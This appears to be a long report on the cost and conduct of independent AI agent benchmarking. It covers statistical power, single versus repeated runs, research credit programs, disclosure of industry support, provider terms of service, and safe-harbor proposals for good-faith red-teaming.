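A step limit also saves money by ending long runs, but it penalizes models that work in many small steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 desktop computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 109 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53. The benchmark allowed 250 steps, compared with 100 in the earlier OSWorld benchmark. A limit of 100 would have cut short many of Sonnet's attempts and probably few of Sol's. Sonnet scored 76.4% and Sol 74.8%, so the lower limit could have reversed their order.

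Lowering the effort setting reduces a model's output and doesn't always hurt the score. Hugging Face notes that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. But a low score at low effort is weak evidence about what the model can do at its best.

When a language model does the grading, switching to a smaller grader can work better than making a large one reason less. Wang and colleagues compared automatic graders with human judgments of whether agents had completed each part of a task. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort was right 94.1% of the time and cost about $250. Turning off its reasoning reduced accuracy to 83.8% but cut the cost by only 24%, because most of the cost came from reading screenshots. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was right 91.2% of the time at maximum effort and cost about $15.

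### How small a difference the test can detect

A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons. The tasks are only a sample of those the benchmark could have contained, and an agent may fail a task today that it would pass tomorrow. The standard error measures the typical size of the resulting error. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, it is:

*√(p(1 − p) / n)*

A score of 50% on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If an evaluator tests two models separately, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.9 × √2, or 4.1 points. Their scores must then differ by about 8 points (1.96 × 4.1) for the evaluator to tell them apart at the 95% level. With only 100 tasks, they must differ by about 14 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains these statistics for language model testing.

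The university group will give all its models the same tasks, so it can compare them task by task. Tasks that both models pass or both fail do not affect the gap between them. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the results differ, the standard error of the gap is approximately √(*d*/*n*). If the results differ on 73 of the 300 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.6 points is enough to tell the models apart. Comparing task by task helps most when the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, the results would differ on about half the tasks and the threshold would again be 8 points.

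Repeated attempts average out an agent's luck on each task, but they don't change which tasks are in the benchmark. For example, an agent might pass half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Eight attempts per task would reduce the standard error of its score from 2.9 points to 2.4, and more attempts could never reduce it below 2.3. Running eight times as many tasks once each would cost the same and reduce it to 1.0.

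Suppose two models both fit this description and agree on which tasks are easy, except for a tenth of the tasks that are easy for one model and hard for the other. A single attempt at 300 tasks would again give different results on about 73 of them. More attempts or tasks would reduce the gap needed to tell the models apart:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Rollouts per model | Gap needed at the 95% level |
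|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5.6 points |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 4.4 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 4.0 points |
| 150 | 8 | 1,200 | 4.7 points |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 3.7 points |
| 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 3.3 points |

If the true gap is the same size as the one in the table, the test will detect it only about half the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) therefore recommends using a power analysis to calculate in advance how many runs are needed to detect a difference of the expected size.

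The table also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, rules for retrying failed requests and outside services among the causes of variation. A temporary problem at the provider could affect many tasks at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a significance test on one run of each system can't establish that the systems themselves differ, because a second run might give another result.

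### Benchmarks that run each model once

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that most papers on agents use a single run per task. Its researchers collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

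Cost is one reason researchers rely on a single run. OSWorld-Pro tested each of its 14 models once, following OSWorld's practice. Wang and colleagues believe OSWorld's creators used single runs because a run can cost thousands of dollars and because more than 300 tasks should keep the variation small. They say they ran each of their own automatic graders only once to save money, after early experiments had given consistent results.

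OSWorld-Pro's 305 tasks are too few to rank the best models. The top six scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, but separate tests of that size can only distinguish models at least about 7 points apart. At the token costs per task given in the paper, a second run of all 14 models would have cost about $12,800 before grading. A second run of GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have cost about $156.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also relied on single runs. Eight runs would cost $320,000, and removing half the tasks would reduce that to about $160,000, still four times the cost of the original run. Hugging Face reported in April 2026 that the leaderboard had paused testing of new models to work on reliability. Some benchmarks include repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for instance, has only 89 tasks, but each agent attempts every task five times.

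### What the university group can cut

The university group's original plan uses its whole budget. Batching won't help with agent tasks, and early stopping could distort the scores the group wants to publish. The group can halve the bill by halving the number of models, tasks or attempts. The table uses the group's average budget of $1.04 per rollout and the same assumptions about the models as before.

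| Plan | Rollouts | Cost | Gap needed | What the group loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 300 tasks, eight attempts | 9,600 | $10,000 | 3.3 points | Any reserve |
| Two models, 300 tasks, eight attempts | 4,800 | $5,000 | 3.3 points | Five of the six comparisons between models |
| Four models, 150 tasks, eight attempts | 4,800 | $5,000 | 4.7 points | Precision and coverage |
| Four models, 300 tasks, four attempts | 4,800 | $5,000 | 3.7 points | Some precision and evidence of consistency |

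Testing fewer models makes sense only if readers care mainly about two of them. Cutting tasks reduces precision the most, although the group could limit the loss by using published logs to pick tasks of medium difficulty. It could then rank the models, but it couldn't compare their scores with results on the full benchmark.

Cutting the number of attempts at each task does the least damage to the ranking, but the group would no longer directly measure how often a model succeeds eight times in a row. Hugging Face cites an agent whose success rate on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. A group that wanted to know whether an airline could rely on these models should keep the eight attempts and test fewer models.

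For a ranking, the best choice is probably four models, 300 tasks and four attempts. The group could spend part of the remaining $5,000 on four more attempts for any two models whose scores are too close to separate. It should set that rule before seeing any results, because adding attempts until a gap looks convincing would too often produce a difference that isn't real.

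## Finding credits, grants and shared computing

The university group may not have to pay its whole bill in cash. Several AI companies give researchers research credits, which the provider deducts from the API bill until they run out or expire. A company's credits usually cover only its own models, so comparing four companies' models may take four applications, each with its own timetable and conditions. Governments and foundations also support evaluation through grants and shared computers.

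### Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, which last a year and work on any of its public models. OpenAI uses the program to support research on the responsible deployment, risks and social effects of AI, and particularly wants to help early-stage researchers with little funding. The *Researcher Access Program application* lists topics including misuse, fairness, economic effects and how well models transfer their knowledge to unfamiliar tasks. Benchmarking is not listed separately, but the university group could present its study as research on knowledge transfer.

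Anthropic's AI for Science program is far more generous. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* raised the limit from $20,000 to $50,000 per project, opened the program to more fields and invited any researcher to apply. The program is for high-impact scientific projects, and a ranking of commercial models may not qualify. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also gives credits, for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). A test of whether agents deceive their users would fit that program better than a test of how well they book flights.

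Google's Gemini Academic Program is the closest match for the group. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists "Evaluations and benchmarks" first among the research areas, and successful applicants get higher rate limits as well as credits. Google decides the size of each award. It also gives out research credits for Google Cloud, its cloud computing service. According to Google's *Application guidelines*, faculty and postdoctoral researchers can receive up to $5,000 once, and PhD students up to $1,000 a year.

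| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic AI for Science | Google Gemini Academic Program | Google Cloud research credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award | $1,000 | $50,000 per project | Google decides | $5,000, or $1,000 a year for PhD students |
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or research institutions, research nonprofits | Any researcher outside the excluded countries | Academic researchers in supported countries | Faculty, postdocs, nonprofit labs, PhD students |
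| Subjects | Responsible use, risks and social effects of AI | High-impact science | Any science, with benchmarks among the priorities | Any academic field |
| What it pays for | Any public OpenAI model | Public Claude models, but only Opus-class ones for biology and chemistry | Gemini API | Most Google Cloud computing services |
| Time to a decision | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks to receive credits | Monthly review | Monthly review | 6–8 weeks |
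| Expiry | 12 months | 6 months | No fixed date, but Google can withdraw access | 365 days |
| Higher rate limits | Separate request | Not included | Included | Not included |
| Exemption from usage rules | No | No | Not included | No |
| Conditions | Report safety and security problems immediately | Take part in surveys and interviews, allow publicity | None listed | Use only for the stated project, acknowledge the award |

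The six-month expiry for AI for Science comes from an Anthropic help page written when the limit was still $20,000, so applicants should check whether the expiry applies to the larger awards.

None of these programs requires researchers to delay their results or get the company's approval. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API, including work on weaknesses and bias, but asks researchers to report any safety or security problems immediately. Anthropic's official rules let it use recipients' names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and permanently, without paying or notifying them. This condition could be more awkward for evaluators, since a group that has just ranked Claude against its rivals may not want to appear in an advertisement for it.

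OpenAI and Anthropic also give researchers free subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that recipients get OpenAI's most advanced models through 2027 and can each invite four collaborators. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted seats for one year. These offers can help researchers write code or read logs, but a chat subscription doesn't normally include the thousands of API calls in a benchmark run.

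### How many passes an award buys

The group's best plan, with four models, 300 tasks and four attempts per task, costs $5,000. If Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the models, its four passes through the tasks cost about $1,580 with caching. That leaves about $1,140 for each of the other three models, or $285 per pass.

OpenAI's maximum award would therefore buy three and a half passes for a model at that average price, and the group would have to add only $140 to finish testing the model. Anthropic's maximum of $50,000 would buy about 126 passes of Fable 5.2 with caching, or 35 if the cache failed completely. If the group won both awards, its own share of the $5,000 bill would fall to about $2,420.

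Longer tasks use up a small award much faster. PaperBench costs about $466 per paper with the cheaper grader, so $1,000 would cover two of its 20 papers. GPT-5.5 cost $16.50 per attempt on the research and engineering tasks that Li and colleagues used, so $1,000 would pay for 60 of the 108 attempts they gave each model.

Google Cloud credits could pay for machines. A $5,000 award would cover the $2,700 of processor time for one full run of MLE-Bench. A group would need to confirm that Google allows the credits to be spent on Gemini models, because Google lists their uses as storage, computing and data analysis.

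Credits are a poor way to test a model in its first weeks on sale. If the group applied to OpenAI in early January, it would wait until the March review and then another four to six weeks for the credits, which would arrive in late April or May. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released three versions of Fable. The group could spend the OpenAI credits on whichever public model was newest when they arrived, but customers would already have chosen models without its results. Monthly reviews at Anthropic and Google shorten the wait.

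Uneven awards can also distort a comparison. If Anthropic gives the group $50,000 and another company gives it nothing, the group will be tempted to do all its debugging on Claude and may end up with a scaffold that suits Claude best. It can avoid this by setting the same number of trial runs and scored attempts for every model before it applies, and keeping to those numbers no matter who pays.

### Money, rate limits and permission

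A researcher with credits can still hit a rate limit. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells recipients to request a higher limit separately. Those on the free tier must first register a payment card, with a temporary $5 hold, even though the credits will cover their usage.

Credits don't exempt researchers from the usual rules. Anthropic applies its normal enforcement to AI for Science recipients even when they are red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. If too many of their prompts break the rules, the safety team can act against their account. OpenAI also holds recipients to its usage policies, and directs anyone it has suspended by mistake to an appeal form. Researchers need a safe harbor for protection, which is a separate promise not to punish good-faith testing.

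A group planning risky tests should therefore get written permission as well as credits. OpenAI and Anthropic both screen research proposals, so an applicant could easily take an award as approval of the proposed methods. But the people who enforce the usage policy may never have seen the proposal.

### Public computers and grants

Publicly funded computers are most useful for testing open-weight models. The National Science Foundation launched the US National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and AI tools. Researchers can use allocated computer time to run an open-weight model, have one grade answers, or host the software in which agents work.

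The university group has chosen four closed models, which it can't run on a public supercomputer, so free machine time would cover very little of its bill. Replacing one of them with an open-weight model would save more money.

Cash grants are more flexible than credits because an evaluator can spend them with any provider. The company under test also doesn't decide who gets them. Governments already fund some outside evaluators. METR lists the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But grants take time to win, and a public funder has its own priorities. A group may need a grant for its core work and credits to add particular models.

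### Do company programs reach the right people?

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that company access programs were an inadequate substitute for independent access because they reached too narrow a range of researchers, had too little funding and weren't independent of the companies' interests. Many of the 23 authors had a strong impression, based partly on informal discussions with colleagues, that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get in, while researchers without connections sometimes never received an answer.

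These discussions are weak evidence of favoritism. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their sample left out people who had avoided safety research or had been deterred from it. They also suggested that the silence may simply have been due to companies having a backlog of applications and few staff to read them. Outsiders would need acceptance rates and the reasons for rejections to tell whether companies prefer friendly researchers.

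The programs now reach more people. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues recorded researcher access programs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, but none at Google. Google now has a program that lists benchmarks as a priority, and Anthropic accepts applications from any researcher who doesn't live in an excluded place, such as China, Russia or Iran. Journalists still have few options, because OpenAI and Google require an institutional affiliation and a newspaper's test of chatbots is unlikely to qualify as high-impact science.

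Anthropic doesn't reply individually to unsuccessful AI for Science applicants because it receives so many applications, while OpenAI promises an email after each review.

Whether the funding is enough depends on the company and the benchmark. A $50,000 award from Anthropic is more than the $40,000 that the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost, but it couldn't pay for the whole leaderboard because Anthropic's credits don't work on other companies' models. OpenAI's $1,000 nearly covers one model in the university group's small study but is far too little for PaperBench. OpenAI won't extend an award or add to it, so a researcher who runs out must apply again and wait for the next quarterly review.

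The companies have made the least progress on independence, because they still choose the recipients. Anthropic does so in its "sole discretion", and Google can withdraw credits and API access whenever it wants. In a Knight First Amendment Institute summary of the 2024 proposals, several of the same researchers called for larger programs with impartial review of applications. A panel of outside academics could review applications while the company kept control of the total budget. Until such a system exists, a researcher who expects to need credits again next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

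The companies can reasonably reply that some access is better than none. OpenAI's credits let a student with no research budget test a leading model, and recipients don't have to give up the right to publish. Longpre and colleagues themselves called access programs laudable, especially those with subsidized credits. Anthropic points out that anyone who can't wait for its monthly review can pay for API use in the meantime.

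Credits also cost a company less than their face value. If a provider spends 50 cents on computing for every dollar it charges, a $1,000 award costs it $500, or less if the work runs on machines that would otherwise be idle. In return, the company learns about faults in its product and may gain a customer. Google offers faculty a second award if they refer two qualified colleagues to its cloud credit program. Its *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* require recipients to confirm that the credits won't harm Google's ability to do business with their institution.

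The low cost of these programs is a good reason to have them, but it doesn't do much to justify small awards. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free use of its best models for more than a year, so it can probably afford more than $1,000 for a researcher who wants to test them. Fraud and the work of reviewing applications are better reasons to keep first awards small and reserve larger ones for groups that have already published sound results.

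### Who pays at established evaluators

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, named this free access as one of the organization's conflicting incentives in an earlier fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

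When Barnes wrote the post, METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Free tokens are harder to give up because METR would have to buy tokens instead or run fewer tests.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 compute budget from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, in July 2026. This is enough to pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard 15 times. Coefficient Giving gave another $22.7 million in general support in October. With budgets like these, Epoch AI can buy API use like any other customer, without needing a company's approval for each project.

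Epoch AI also works for the companies whose models it tests. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and its work for clients includes developing benchmarks and running evaluations. Epoch AI commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

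ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle and game benchmarks, accepts money and API credits from AI companies. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize discloses this support and gives sponsors no control over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about its models. An academic panel reviews the methods but doesn't check every result.

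ARC Prize's testing policy rules out any special influence for sponsors over benchmark development. That is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, which offers select donors the chance to join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks. The conflict matters because five frontier AI companies sponsored ARC Prize while it was developing ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize could resolve the conflict by barring donors with a stake in an AI company from those groups.

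ARC Prize limits each evaluation run to $10,000 and uses a single run instead of an average. So even though it accepts credits, it still has to trade off cost against precision, as smaller groups do.

### What to disclose about credits

Google suggests that papers using its cloud credits include a one-sentence acknowledgment naming the program and the award number. Readers can see from this that Google helped, but not how much it gave or which results depended on the credits. The wording would be the same for a $500 credit used for debugging and a $50,000 credit that covered an entire study.

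MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, provides a better model of disclosure. Its *Financial Transparency* lists free ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI as a non-cash donation, with a date and an estimated value of $120,000. Readers can compare that figure with the organization's other income, which they can't do with METR's word "significant".

A benchmark paper should state who provided credits, how much they were worth at list prices and which runs they paid for. It should also mention any higher rate limits, early access or conditions that came with the credits, and whether the company saw the results before publication. If only one company gave credits, the paper should explain how the number of trial runs and scored attempts was kept equal across companies' models.

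The university group could write: "OpenAI gave this project $1,000 in API credits, which paid for about 1,050 of the 1,200 attempts by its model. We paid for the rest. OpenAI did not review the results before publication." Readers could then see that the award affected one of the four models and covered most of the cost of testing it.

Credits shouldn't change the cost reported for a model. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, whatever support it has received. If the group reported only its own spending, OpenAI's model would appear to cost $140 to test instead of $1,140. Readers would underestimate the price of repeating the study and might conclude the model was unusually cheap.

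## Checking whether the terms of service allow the test

A provider's terms of service apply to a benchmark run no matter who pays for it. An evaluator who breaks the terms, or appears to, can lose access before the run is finished.

The terms often run to several documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to anyone with an API key. They also bind customers to a policy on supported countries, extra terms for particular services, and a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Users of the Claude chat website accept separate consumer terms. OpenAI has different terms for individuals, businesses and schools.

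Providers also revise these documents. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, on the site ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates those terms to 17 June 2025, and the site dates OpenAI's terms for individuals to 1 January 2026. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, so an evaluator should save a copy of every document that applied on the first day of a run.

### Clauses that could catch a benchmark

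Anthropic's commercial terms don't forbid benchmarking, and they give customers ownership of the model's outputs. The risk for testers comes from broader clauses aimed mainly at copycats and people with harmful purposes. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collects many such clauses from terms dated between 2023 and early 2025. The table's examples come from Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's *Education Terms*.

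| Subject of the clause | Wording | Source | A benchmark it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated extraction | "Automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | OpenAI | A script that types exam questions into a chat website |
| Reverse engineering | "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Anthropic | A test that infers a model's size from its answers |
| Safeguards | "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | OpenAI | A test of how well a model resists attempts to make it misbehave |
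| Competing models | "build a competing product or service" | Anthropic | A comparison that a developer uses to improve its own model |
| Suspension | "reasonably believes or determines" | Anthropic | Any test with requests that look like misuse |

Bans on automated extraction rarely affect an API benchmark, because APIs are meant for automated use. OpenAI's 2023 terms for individuals explicitly exempted API use. The bans matter more to someone who wants to test the chat product the public uses. A researcher with one of OpenAI's free ChatGPT subscriptions, for example, may have to enter the questions by hand. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned all automated tools in its February 2025 terms, so an outsider with 1,000 test prompts would have had to enter each one by hand.

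Ordinary benchmarks don't involve reverse engineering, but research on how a model works can come close to it. Researchers have used a closed model's outputs to work out the exact values of some of its layers. Google's February 2025 terms for its Gemini API forbade customers to extract or replicate "any component of the Services", including the model's weights. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in wording from 2024, also prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks". In 2024 OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, so testing whether a model's explanations match its reasoning could also get a researcher banned.

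The clause on safeguards is the biggest problem for safety testers, especially when combined with a usage policy. Usage policies generally cover what the customer asks for, so a benchmark that requests harmful material to measure how often the model refuses may break the rules even if the model refuses every time. Some tests that involve no obvious danger may also break them. OpenAI's January 2025 policy barred users from generating campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. A test of political persuasion might need such materials, although the researchers would never send them to voters.

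Clauses on competing models vary in breadth. OpenAI's mid-2025 *Services Agreement* for businesses forbids using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft's July 2024 terms forbade using its AI services to improve any other AI service, "directly or indirectly". Read literally, that could cover a published comparison that helped a rival fix its product. Cohere's research arm went further with its downloadable Aya Expanse model by including benchmarking in a ban on generating synthetic data for commercial purposes.

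Other terms permit some training on outputs. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model* allows customers to train models that don't compete with its own. OpenAI's Business Terms allowed customers to train classifiers on outputs if they didn't distribute the classifiers. Either rule would probably permit the small classifiers that EarlyEval trains on agents' past runs, at least if the researchers kept them private.

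Anthropic can enforce its terms by suspending a customer it reasonably believes has broken the usage policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for lost data or other losses. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice. The two sides must first try to settle any dispute informally, and either can go to arbitration after 45 days.

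If Anthropic suspended the university group after 900 of its 1,200 attempts with Claude Fable 5.2, the group would have spent about $1,185. Fable 5.2 came out only two months after Fable 5.1, so by the time an arbitrator heard the case, customers might have moved on to a newer model.

### What the 2024 study found

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies for their main systems: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection's Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. They recorded whether outsiders could use a public API, see more than the final output, join a researcher access program or earn rewards for reporting security flaws. They also checked whether there was legal protection and how each company enforced its usage policy.

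| Company | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave users some reason for its decisions | Offered an appeal | Protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Security research and academic research on model safety |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Security research only |
| Google | No | Yes | No | None |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Meta | No | No | No | Security research only |
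| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | None |
| Cohere | No | No | No | Permission for stress tests if researchers reported harmful outputs |

No company did all three of explaining its enforcement, giving reasons and offering an appeal. A researcher who lost an account might therefore not know why, which makes it hard to contest the ban or avoid another.

These findings come from public documents, but the evidence of harm to research is more limited. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. The one case they described concerns Reid Southen, an artist and coauthor of the study, who investigated whether Midjourney's images plagiarized existing work. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. In its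 terms at the time, Midjourney told users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The evidence of self-censorship comes from the same informal discussions as the impression of favoritism at OpenAI. Some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, and some had an incentive to choose milder tests, such as ones that produced text instead of offensive images. Researchers also concentrated on Llama 2, which they could run without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Fear of suspension could explain this pattern, but researchers also had reason to choose OpenAI's models because they were among the most capable and widely used.

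The study established that companies could punish good-faith testing under their own rules and that at least some researchers lost access. It couldn't show how many researchers had lost accounts, how many suspensions were mistakes or how much research never took place. Measuring the wider effect would require surveying researchers who had dropped projects as well as those who had gone ahead.

Some of the terms have changed since. Midjourney removed its threat after researchers objected. Meta lifted its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Two months later, its Llama 3.2 policy forbade users to circumvent safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley also report that AI companies have threatened researchers over unwelcome results by accusing them of distillation, which means training a new model on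 another model's outputs. They don't name the companies or say how often this has happened.

### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises to researchers. Under one, the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. It would waive any terms that forbid the research and treat the research as authorized under US anti-hacking law. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

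In return, researchers would test only the agreed systems, protect users' privacy and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for 90 days to give the company time to fix it, but a newer model may have replaced the tested one by then.

A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, even for a test, so only governments can provide that protection. The promise is also weaker if the company alone judges whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta did in 2024.

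The technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account. A company could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and issue them with access keys, and hold each institution responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could review accounts itself:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving the institution, the API key, the timetable and any sensitive topics.
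2. If the account is later flagged, staff look for a registration.
3. They check that the institution is a recognized one, that the flagged requests fit the plan and that the researcher has followed the rules for reporting flaws.
4. If they still have concerns, they suspend the account and tell the institution why.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

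Companies worry that people with bad intentions would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a person's conduct, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because courts judge conduct after the event. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because an impostor might obtain dangerous information before anyone reviewed the account.

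Registration reduces that risk but excludes people without an institution. Southen, an independent artist, would probably have failed the check in step 3. Companies could avoid this by protecting unaffiliated researchers who test for lesser harms, such as copied images or biased answers, and requiring an institution's approval for tests involving weapons or computer attacks.

Of the seven companies, OpenAI came closest to adopting the legal safe harbor. It had already promised to protect security research, and in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, it extended the promise to academic research on model safety. The scope of the promise remained unclear. OpenAI's appeal form for researchers with credits is one part of a technical safe harbor.

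### When the evaluator is a competitor

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic did so after discovering that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, while they prepared to release GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety.

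OpenAI called such comparisons standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. According to a WIRED passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, the results helped OpenAI adjust its own models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but left it unclear how this would work alongside the ban.

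The dispute shows how hard it is to separate a rival's evaluation from its product development. If OpenAI finds that Claude handles questions about self-harm better than GPT-5 does, it has a safety result and a reason to change GPT-5. The prompts and API calls are the same for both purposes, so a provider can't tell from its logs what a competitor will do with the answers.

Anthropic's exception for benchmarking came from a spokesperson and doesn't appear in the company's commercial terms, which allow competing uses only with its express approval. A rival that uses the exception therefore depends on Anthropic continuing to grant it. Outsiders lose from this too, because competitors have the money and skill to find faults that a small university group would miss. A developer's published comparison still warrants care, since the developer chooses which results to release.

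Independent evaluators that don't build models face less risk, but those with industry clients, such as Epoch AI, should also check the clause in which Anthropic forbids customers from helping others build a competing product with its services. If an evaluator tested Claude for a rival that planned to train on the answers, it could be in breach as well. The evaluator's contract with the client should say whether the client will receive Claude's full outputs or only the scores.

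### Whether the terms would hold up in court

Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms would be difficult to enforce. When they wrote, they knew of no AI company that had gone to court to enforce them, despite clear evidence of misuse.

A copyright owner can attach conditions to a license because anyone who copies the work without a license infringes the copyright. But the US Copyright Office doesn't recognize copyright in text that has no human author, which rules out most of what a model writes. Copyright may not cover a model's weights either, because courts may regard them as purely functional. A company with no copyright to license has to rely on the contract alone to enforce its terms.

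An API customer has probably entered into a valid contract. US courts generally enforce terms that users had to click to accept, but not terms that merely appear on a website. However, federal copyright law can override a contract that creates the equivalent of a copyright. This is called preemption, and federal appeals courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties could survive preemption, and many courts have followed it. The Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, which covers California, are more willing to find such contracts preempted.

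Bans on competing models are the terms most likely to be unenforceable. They restrict the use of text that nobody owns, and they resemble agreements not to compete, which often violate antitrust law and California refuses to enforce. Under Anthropic's terms, California law covers customers outside Europe, but disputes go to private arbitration, so a judge might never rule on the ban.

Courts have good reasons to uphold narrow bans on harmful uses, so these bans are more likely to be enforceable. They are also the bans that safety testers are most likely to break, so Henderson and Lemley's argument is more useful to a developer that trains on a rival's outputs than to a university that tests whether a model will help with fraud.

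Even a provider that won its case might recover little, because it would struggle to prove that a test had caused a measurable loss. It also couldn't enforce the contract against people who never agreed to it, such as a stranger who trained a model on logs the university group had published.

AI companies have another reason to avoid court. They trained their models on text from other people's websites, sometimes in possible violation of those sites' terms. A ruling that made website terms easier to enforce could harm them more than stopping one user would help them.

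### Why a ban deters without a lawsuit

A provider can close an account within minutes, without winning any of these arguments or proving a loss, and the evaluator then has to persuade it to reverse the decision. The evaluator may also be unable to open another account. Longpre and colleagues describe blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses.

A ban costs the provider one customer's fees but can end an evaluator's line of work. A leaderboard that can't include the newest models soon loses its readers. A ban may also stop the evaluator's other projects. Suppose a laboratory runs ten projects through one account, and one of them is a safety test with a 5% chance of getting the account suspended. Its director might reasonably cancel the test to protect the other nine projects, even if the test is lawful and important.

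Uncertainty about enforcement makes the threat of a ban a stronger deterrent. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a new kind of test, so one unexplained suspension can discourage groups that the provider has never contacted. Bans also deter honest researchers more than criminals, who have no long-term research program to protect.

Providers need the power to act quickly. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips and talked to voters. Enforcing the terms through a lawsuit could easily have taken until after the election. The case for reform is therefore strongest for having providers give reasons for suspensions and offer prompt, independent appeals, because they could still suspend dangerous accounts.

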